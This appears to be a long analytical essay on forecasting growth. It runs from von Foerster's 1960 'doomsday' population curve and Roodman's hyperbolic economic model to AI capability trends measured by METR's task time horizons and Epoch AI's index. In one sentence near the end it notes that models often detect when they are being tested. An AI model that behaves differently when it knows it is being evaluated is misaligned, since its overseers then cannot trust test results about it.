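One well-known forecast of this kind has now passed its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with numbers, and fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They got

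*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates were typically within about 7% of the curve. In the terms used above, *b* was about 1.01, so the time until the curve reached infinity was almost exactly 1 divided by the growth rate. The curve's doubling time was always about half the time remaining: 33 years when the paper appeared and five years by late 2016.

The exact day was a joke, since the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. But von Foerster and his co-authors had reasons to trust the curve. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the formula and the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

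World population had only just passed 8 billion by the date. Writers disagree about when it left the curve. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until around 1993, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence from the late 1970s. They probably disagree because a total and its growth rate leave the curve at different times. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an analysis for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, records that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The 1968 peak was above the formula's 1.7% for that year, but the formula's rate then rose to 2.1% by 1980 and nearly 3% by 1993, while the real rate fell. The lead that population had built up kept the total close to the curve for more than a decade after the growth rate had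 left it, so an analyst who checked only totals would have noticed the change much later. A fit to data from 1700 to 2000, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), still puts the infinity in 2030.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had allowed for a slowdown, since their subtitle made infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. They ended by urging society to reduce the average number of children per family to just above two, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster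 wanted people to act before the planet's finite resources forced them to.

Demographers made the more basic objection that population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop, according to a *Science* report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). This limit rules out an infinite population but very little else, because the formula's doubling time falls to nine months only around the middle of 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion. The curve had failed three decades earlier for a different reason. One critic, the public health expert Harold Dorn, wrongly predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable.

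A model fails where it predicts an infinity, but it may start failing much sooner, and the infinity doesn't show what will happen instead. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's population curve by replacing a more complicated growth term with an approximation that holds only while the population is small on a certain scale. The approximation therefore breaks down near the infinity, where the population is no longer small. But the original term rises even faster, so using it would make the infinity come sooner. Population growth slowed because of people's choices about having children, which neither version includes.

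### An infinite economy

Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. On average, the economy grew faster as it became larger.

He says this happens because everyone can use a new idea at once. In his simplest example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice as many workers and factories double output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. Investment at the new level then raises each input from two units to six, which multiplies output by nine, to 36. One more round would multiply it by 49.

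Historical growth has been more uneven than this, so Roodman built a model with random shocks and fitted it to the whole series. Starting from 2019, it gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. The estimated chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69. That estimate depends on the equation being right, since Roodman notes that his simulations allow for chance events and imprecise estimates of the model's constants, but not for uncertainty about the form of the model.

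Roodman's own checks suggest that the form of his model is wrong in places. When he fitted it to the data before a given date and simulated what came next, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, while the four values since 1990 were low. Recent growth would also put the date when the curve reaches infinity in the late 2060s, outside his 95% range. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.65% a year. Roodman's figures for the curve give a *b* of about 0.56, and 1/(0.56 × 0.0365) is about 49 years.

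Roodman thinks output could become enormous but not infinite, because real innovations take time to spread. When he added depletable natural resources to his model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the model's infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run and that the range of possible futures is wide.

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette's fit to both population and output put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They take this date to signal an abrupt change of regime. But they also believe the change has already begun, since population growth peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date. If so, the date is a poor guide to when the change begins.

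### Two forecasts from the same starting point

In AI, the choice of growth law matters long before any infinity. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest task time horizon of any public model at 27 hours. Their doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven months that METR (2026) gives for the period from 2019 to 2025. Suppose that one forecaster expects the faster rate to continue and another expects a return to the slower one. After *t* months, their forecasts differ by a factor of

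2^(*t*/3.6 − *t*/7)

The ratio between the two forecasts reaches 2 after about seven months. After a year, the forecasts are 272 hours (nearly seven working weeks) and 89 hours (just over two), a ratio of about 3. After two years, they are about 2,740 hours (well over a year of full-time work) and 290 hours, a ratio of about 9.

A forecaster who can't choose between the two growth rates could average them, which gives a doubling time of about 4.8 months. If either of the two rates turned out to be right, this forecast would stay within a factor of two of the truth for about 15 months.

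When Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecasts for 2026 in January, the best task time horizon was about five hours. The older trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she allowed for faster growth and guessed 24. By early March, METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

The doubling time has been getting shorter for a while. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. This trend could be smooth acceleration. On episode 47 of the AXRP podcast, METR's David Rein put the task time horizon at about an hour in early 2025. If the horizon was then doubling every seven months, and its growth rate has risen smoothly with its length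 since, *b* is about 0.2 and the horizon would become infinite 26 months from now.

The same figures could come from a single switch to a faster exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had explicitly targeted these areas, where computers can easily check answers and so provide a training signal. A new training method could raise the growth rate once and leave *b* at zero, and growth could slow again when the method stopped producing further gains. A few doubling times are not enough to distinguish a single switch from continuing acceleration.

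An infinite task time horizon would also mean less than an infinite population. A model would have one if it completed half of the tasks at every length, even though it failed the other half.

### Why this differs from the weather

The weather is the usual example of something nobody can forecast far ahead. It is chaotic, which means tiny differences in its starting state grow until they make the forecast useless. Meteorologists have good equations for how air moves, but they cannot measure the temperature and wind everywhere. If errors doubled every two days, instruments that halved the starting error would extend the forecast by only two days.

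In exponential growth, an error in the starting level stays proportionally the same. A forecaster who starts from a task time horizon of 27 hours when the true figure is 54 will be wrong by a factor of two both next month and in five years. Faster-than-exponential growth does magnify such errors, because a higher starting level makes the curve reach infinity sooner. Errors in the growth law itself are much more damaging. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

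At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. A 10% error in the doubling time would make a two-year forecast wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Both are much smaller than the factor of 9 between the two forecasts above. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that could change the estimated doubling time. Even so, a change in the trend is probably a bigger risk to forecasts than an error in measuring it.

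Halving the error in a growth rate doubles the prediction horizon, so better knowledge of the growth law would improve a growth forecast more than better instruments improve a weather forecast. That knowledge is also harder to get. Meteorologists can check their forecasts against the weather every day, and over thousands of attempts they have learned how far to trust them. World population has only one history, and von Foerster's curve matched its totals for about thirty years before it failed. Beyond the range of their forecasts, meteorologists can also fall back on seasonal averages, but a quantity that keeps growing has no usual range to return to.

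## The argument that analysts cannot keep pace

Any forecast of AI has to start from what AI can do now, and in 2026 several writers argued that people can no longer keep up even with that. In August, Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the American news company Axios, wrote in an Axios newsletter that talk of the next six months now struck him as "pure fantasy" and that his own "confident line of sight" was six weeks at most (Axios, 2026). He called this "post-processable velocity", a speed of change too great for any person, company, market or government to absorb, understand and respond to as it happens. He wrote that information had moved faster than most people could follow since about 2007, and that AI capability was now doing the same, so a company might write a staffing plan around tasks that software can do a few weeks later.

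VandeHei treats his six-week prediction horizon and his tracking lag, which is his inability to absorb events as they happen, as one condition. His main evidence is his own experience. He reads about AI constantly and has introduced it throughout his company, so he has not fallen behind through neglect, but someone with a narrower question might still do better.

Readers then asked why events felt harder to understand, not just faster. VandeHei (2026), in *Post-processable velocity, part 2*, answered that technology, media, politics and business now constantly trigger changes in one another. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a hypothetical scenario in which AI agents wiped out white-collar jobs by 2028. It drew more than 22 million views, and within days software and payment stocks fell and IBM had its worst day in 25 years. VandeHei attributes the falls to the scenario rather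 than to a new model, so an analyst who knew exactly what every model could do would still have missed them.

In December, VandeHei (2026) made a third version of the complaint in *Post-Comprehensible AI*, arguing that even people with plenty of time may not understand what AI produces. He estimates that fewer than a thousand people build the most advanced AI and that only tens of thousands can follow the problems it solves, so everyone else depends on a "small circle of AI insiders". His main example is the recent machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who expects AI to accelerate nearly every field "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor". Some of his other examples are weaker, such as quantum physics, which puzzled most people, including physicists, long before AI was involved.

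Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that AI is already too fast for institutions and may soon be too fast for its creators. He takes this as a reason to find ways of slowing it down. Passing a bill can take longer than a model generation lasts. People who defend computer networks may still be recovering from one powerful model when a freely downloadable equivalent appears.

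Some people who work with the models every day feel the same. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer" in a post that Business Today's *Never felt this behind* (2025) reported in December 2025. In the longer text, reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), he suspects that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of the past year, and he attributes his failure to do so to a lack of skill. The tools were available to him, but he was behind in learning to use them, which is a small case of the glut that Vinge described.

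Evaluators complain that frontier AI is hard to measure. Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of their November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that researchers have a much clearer recipe for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Cotra had trouble establishing even what AI had already done. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she recalls deciding that AI had clearly overtaken her January forecast that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When she checked, the answer was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

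### Six steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but their complaints fit together:

1. New models arrive faster than analysts can study them.
2. Tests lose their power to measure the newest models, because of benchmark saturation: the leading models all score so high that a test no longer tells them apart.
3. Published studies describe superseded models, while the strongest are undisclosed models that developers use internally and have not released.
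4. Models produce results faster than people can explain them.
5. Therefore analysts' picture of AI is always behind.
6. Therefore their judgements about AI cannot be relied on.

The next three sections take up the evidence for steps 2, 3 and 4. Step 5 hardly needs that evidence, because any study takes time, so its picture of a changing thing is always at least slightly out of date. Economists, for example, can measure a country's growth in the spring only after the spring ends. The first four steps can show how far behind analysts are. Step 1 is the easiest to check because it depends on numbers that anyone can count.

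### How often models arrive

Whether model releases are accelerating depends on what one counts. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship models from seven large developers and finds that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. The investor Tunguz counts monthly releases in the catalogue of the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds no upward trend since November 2025.

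A primary dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, gives a more moderate picture than Segreto's. The institute combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. The institute's list has 58 models released between 1 January and 13 August 2026, or one every 3.9 days. It has 43 for the same period in 2025, so the pace rose by about a third. The true number of releases is higher because the list leaves out models that Epoch AI has not scored.

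Only four of the 58 models advanced the frontier by setting a new record on the index, compared with four of the 43 in the same months of 2025. Since September 2024, the median gap between record-setting models has been 52 days.

### Teams, queues and old news

Suppose a new model comes out every *d* days and one team needs *s* days to study it properly. While the team works, *s*/*d* more models come out, so covering all of them takes *s*/*d* teams. If each study takes 77 days and a new model comes out every 11 days, seven teams are needed.

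If a single team studies the models in order, the delay between each model's release and the publication of its study keeps growing. The first study comes out when its model is 77 days old. The fifth comes out after 385 days, when its model is 341 days old and 31 newer ones have appeared. The team can avoid this by always studying the newest model next, but then it covers only one model in seven.

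The same 77 days give very different answers for the real intervals:

| Models to study | Days between them | Teams required |
|---|---|---|
| All models on Epoch AI's list, 2026 | 3.9 | 20 |
| Flagships of seven developers, early 2026 (Segreto) | 8 | 10 |
| The example above | 11 | 7 |
| Record-setting models (Epoch AI) | 52 | 2 |
| Large steps at the frontier (Tunguz) | about 107 | 1 |

Step 1 is therefore true of any single team that tries to cover everything. It is doubtful for the field as a whole, because governments, universities and companies could plausibly support twenty teams between them. The teams would have to divide up the models instead of all testing the most famous one. Together they would finish a study about every four days, and anyone who had to read them all would face VandeHei's problem again.

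More teams shorten the queue, but each study still takes 77 days. How much that delay matters depends on how fast models improve. If a capability doubles every *T* days, evidence that is *L* days old understates it by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

At the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, the task time horizon of the best model grows by a factor of about 1.3 in 77 days. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows by about 1.6. If a study measured a horizon of 27 hours and was published 77 days later, the best model would by then be at about 35 hours at the slower rate and 44 at the faster one. At the faster rate, the team would have to finish in 40 days to keep the growth to a factor of 1.3. Leicht worries about oversight that relies on regular reports, and asks what might go wrong between two quarterly ones. At the recent pace, the time horizon grows by a factor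 of about 1.8 in a quarter.

An analyst who knows the rate of growth can correct for the delay by multiplying the old figure by 1.6, but any error in the rate makes the correction wrong too. An analyst who still assumed a doubling time of seven months would multiply by 1.3 and report 35 hours instead of 44, about a fifth too low.

### Minor models and samples

One reply to step 1 is that most releases don't need their own study. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google had kept releasing its small, cheap Flash models while its flagship, due in June, had still not appeared. The second of the four, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 154.1 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the first model's 154.4.

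Even a new record may mean little. Each record since September 2024 beat the last by about two points on average, while the margin of error on a single score typically spans five or six. In Epoch AI's July 2026 figures, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. In the September version, Fable 5 led by 0.8. Both leads were much smaller than the typical margin of error, so an analyst lost nothing important by not noticing the change.

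But a model can matter without setting a record. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes a period in July when Fable 5 stayed first on the company's own index while the price of nearly equal performance fell by a factor of two to three. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point less than Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Six developers now had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. An analyst tracking how many companies can supply a powerful model, and how cheaply, would have had to revise their answer even though the top model hadn't changed.

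A second reply is that analysts can estimate the trend from a sample of models. Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024 rests on 13 record-setting models, and fewer would have been enough. Taking every third model in order of release gives three groups of four or five. Straight lines fitted to these groups rise by 12.9, 14.1 and 16.0 points a year, compared with 14.2 for the full set. One team taking 77 days per study could have covered any one of the groups with time left over.

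The choice of sample can also bias the result, since a sample of record-setters includes only the models that did best. As a check, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways for its study of acceleration. One used only models that beat every earlier model, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records.

Sampling works less well for dangers that depend on one model. A sample can give a good estimate of what models are like on average and may still miss the one that is dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A team studying one model in three, chosen without regard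 to such announcements, would have had a two-in-three chance of missing Mythos.

### Analysts have the models too

The models that analysts struggle to follow can also help them. VandeHei himself advises companies to build AI systems that monitor the changes, and considers current technology "more than sufficient" for this. Researchers are adopting the tools quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. The tools help these researchers, but may also leave everyone else with more to read.

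How much time the tools save depends on which parts of a study they can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR had models design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Running tests and writing code are easier to hand over. If such work takes up 50 of the 77 days and AI does it five times as fast, the study takes 37 days, and the effect of the delay at the current pace falls back from 1.6 to about 1.3. People would spend the other 27 days deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and those days would remain even if AI did its part instantly.

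Developers use the same tools to build the next models. If AI halves the time a study takes and also halves the doubling time, *L*/*T* stays the same and analysts are as far behind as before. They narrow the gap only if AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up the developers'.

### Which judgements need current detail

Even if step 5 is true and the picture is months old, step 6 doesn't follow without the further premise that judgements about AI are reliable only when they rest on current detail. This premise holds for only some judgements.

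The argument holds for the question of which model is best. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, so a 77-day study begun when it took the lead would have stayed current for another nine months after publication. Since February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top at about seven weeks. A 77-day study begun when a typical leader appeared would come out about four weeks after another model had replaced it.

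Evidence that AI cannot do something goes out of date as soon as a better model arrives, while evidence that it can do something remains valid, although the developer may later withdraw the model. Karpathy's view of coding agents, programs that write and test software largely by themselves, changed in about two months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* contrasts his scepticism in October 2025 with his later conclusion that the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence that December. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Analysts who corrected for average growth would still have missed this change, because a moderate rise in ability can turn a tool that fails too often to be worth using into one that people rely on.

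Other judgements depend on past results, so a delay does them little harm. Judging whether AI has improved faster since 2024 than before involves years of results, and a missing quarter seldom changes the answer. VandeHei advises executives to avoid plans that require being right about the distant future, to keep a firm general direction and to review their focus and tools every month. His advice also depends on some knowledge staying true, because a monthly review makes sense only if most of what they learn still holds a month later.

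Someone who has to decide whether a new model is safe to release cannot rely on a study of its predecessor. That study may show which dangers to look for, but it cannot show that the new model lacks them. If a study of the new model takes 77 days and the developer releases the model 20 days after the study begins, the public will have been using it for 57 days by the time the study ends.

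## Whether tests still measure the newest models

Researchers learn little from even a study that comes out in time if the new model passes almost every test in it, which is the worry in step 2 of the argument. Individual tests certainly do become too easy. Whether measurement as a whole is failing depends on how quickly researchers can replace those tests and on what they want to measure.

### How a test wears out

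*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to international law. Random guessing yields 25%. When researchers published the test in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Since 2024 all frontier models have scored between 88% and 93%, and developers have stopped reporting the results.

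Models kept improving after their MMLU scores levelled off. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-4.1 almost nine points above the first GPT-4o, which is more than half a year of progress at the recent rate, but the two models differ by only 1.5 percentage points on MMLU. An analyst relying on MMLU alone would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

Researchers respond by writing harder tests. MMLU's lead author helped write Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025. The best model at the time scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 the leader, Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%. That is almost the same score as GPT-3 got on MMLU in 2020, though Gemini 3.1 is far more capable. A new test separates the newest models again, but its scores cannot be compared directly with scores on the old one.

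### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's task time horizon avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on a single scale, the time they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to write code for graphics chips that makes a program for testing share trades run much faster.

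Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, first attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's record of success and failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

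ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's probability of completing a task that takes people a time *t*. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher *α*, while *β* shows how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so

task time horizon = 2^(*α*/*β*)

Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those they complete 50% of the time, which makes *β* about 0.6. A model with a task time horizon of one hour would then complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

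The number of hours a task takes also depends on who does it. On a small set of jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. A job that takes a contractor 12 hours might take a maintainer from 40 minutes to about two and a half hours. The task time horizon is closer to the contractor's time, because the people METR times are new to each task.

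The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

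METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of the first version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released two years later, at an hour. Models crossed the easy stretch in those two years, so some of the growth in that period may reflect the choice of tasks. The choice of tasks cannot explain the growth since then, because task difficulty rises fairly steadily above half an hour.

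### Five hours or sixty-six

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its January suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

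To see why the interval is so wide, suppose a suite contains 20 tasks of eight hours each and nothing longer. With *β* at 0.6, a model with a true horizon of 16 hours should complete about 13 of them, and one with a horizon of 32 hours about 15. Luck alone can easily change the count by two, so the test can barely detect a doubling. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

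An interval from 5 to 66 hours covers almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Analysts could tell that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models but not by how much. Lee concluded that nobody knew whether the apparent acceleration that winter was real. Step 2 was true of the field's best-known measure during those months.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many attempts produce no usable completion time. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the two harder groups of tasks. At four attempts per task, fifty 160-hour tasks would cost about $1.6 million in wages. A government or a large developer could afford that. Finding experienced programmers willing to leave their jobs for a month may be harder,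 and the task time horizon would grow by about another fifth while they worked.

### METR's November update

METR kept adding new models to its original chart until Claude Mythos in May 2026. Kinniment and colleagues moved to a new set of tasks in their update of 20 November. Some take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others are more open-ended. The 27-hour task time horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time come from the new tasks with checkable answers. The harder tasks made the newest models measurable again, but on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested, which makes human performance less useful as a standard.

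In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around these figures by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the task time horizons by 28% to 47%, so a 10-hour horizon would become about 13 to 15 hours.

The choice of tasks affects the trend more than these corrections do. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Analysts can't run new tests on a withdrawn model, so a long trend has to combine results from different sets of tasks.

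### Work that a program cannot mark

The November update also covered tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America describes one in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Another was the evaluation-design task, which gave METR's staff nothing useful. METR nevertheless rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is consistent with the evaluation-design result only if the bar is lower than the standard of work METR would actually use.

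Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A program can mark thousands of coding attempts overnight, but a person has to read each evaluation design, and two readers may disagree about it. This difficulty would remain even if METR had unlimited money for longer tasks.

Test results may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate the length of tasks that OpenAI's and Google's models should complete 80% of the time. He compared these estimates with data the companies had published on how their models perform internally. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

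Naam's comparison uses extrapolations from another index rather than METR's measurements of those models. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If nobody can do 15% of the tasks that staff hand over, perhaps because a file is missing, a model must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With *β* at 0.6, that alone would shorten the measured task length by a factor of five. The estimate and OpenAI's figure would still differ by a factor of about seven, so Naam is probably right that the tests overstate what the models can do.

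It is less clear whether models are also improving more slowly at real work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, though four months of one company's work is not much evidence. Models often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

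METR has instead tried measuring how much models help people. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of test has no pass mark for every model to exceed, but each result takes a skilled person's working day, and the pilot covered only one task. METR has also assessed how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

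### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's index avoids timing people altogether. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. For a given model and test, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* · (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the test separates models. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test, provided that enough of them overlap. The table shows expected scores on two invented tests with *s* = 0.1.

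| Model's capability | Score if difficulty is 150 | Score if difficulty is 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 98.2% |
| 160 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 180 | 95% | 99.9% |

The easier test is saturated and barely separates these models, but the harder one still separates them. As old tests become less useful, new ones can replace them while keeping results on the same scale.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two. Frontier scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. For models without this training, the rate is 6 points a year.

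In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend would have raised June's record of 162 to about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of it. Given the usual margin of error, the true lead could be much smaller.

The index is also less precise for the most capable models. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is about 3 points wide, while the interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is more than 6 points wide. This is partly because Fable 5 is further from the model whose score is set at 150. Still, 6 points is less than half a year of progress, a much smaller uncertainty than METR's for Opus 4.6.

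### A measure without a ceiling

Another measure, pretraining loss, needs neither exam questions nor people to time. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss is its average error:

*L* = −(1/*n*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.30. If that probability rises to one in eight, the loss falls to 2.08.

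Ordinary text is never completely predictable, so a model cannot get a perfect score for predicting it. Researchers can measure very small improvements by testing models on millions of tokens. To compare two models fairly, they must use the same text and account for differences in how the models divide it into tokens.

The larger drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. o3 probably had a similar pretraining loss to GPT-4o, because most of o3's improvement over GPT-4o came from later training that rewarded correct answers. Yet Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at about 129 and o3 at 147. An analyst watching only the loss would have missed that gain of about 18 points, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Any limit on AI development that relies on pretraining loss is weaker for the same reason.

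### Better, but by how much?

Gregory Lewis, a critic of task time horizons cited by Nguyen and Fithian, argued in August 2026 that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, but a pupil who improves from 40% to 60% in mathematics has not necessarily learned as much as one who improves from 60% to 80%. The score is also an imperfect measure of how well the pupil answers such questions, which is an imperfect measure of mathematical ability. Lewis thinks both problems apply to every measure of AI.

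Lewis argues that minutes of task time horizon are not equal units of capability. He gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If every minute counted equally, the 426 minutes added by that one update would represent more progress than all previous AI development combined, which he finds absurd. He suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so a model that improved steadily would show exponential growth in its time horizon. Epoch AI's index and task time horizons may therefore show the same progress on different scales, even though the index rises in a straight line while time horizons keep doubling.

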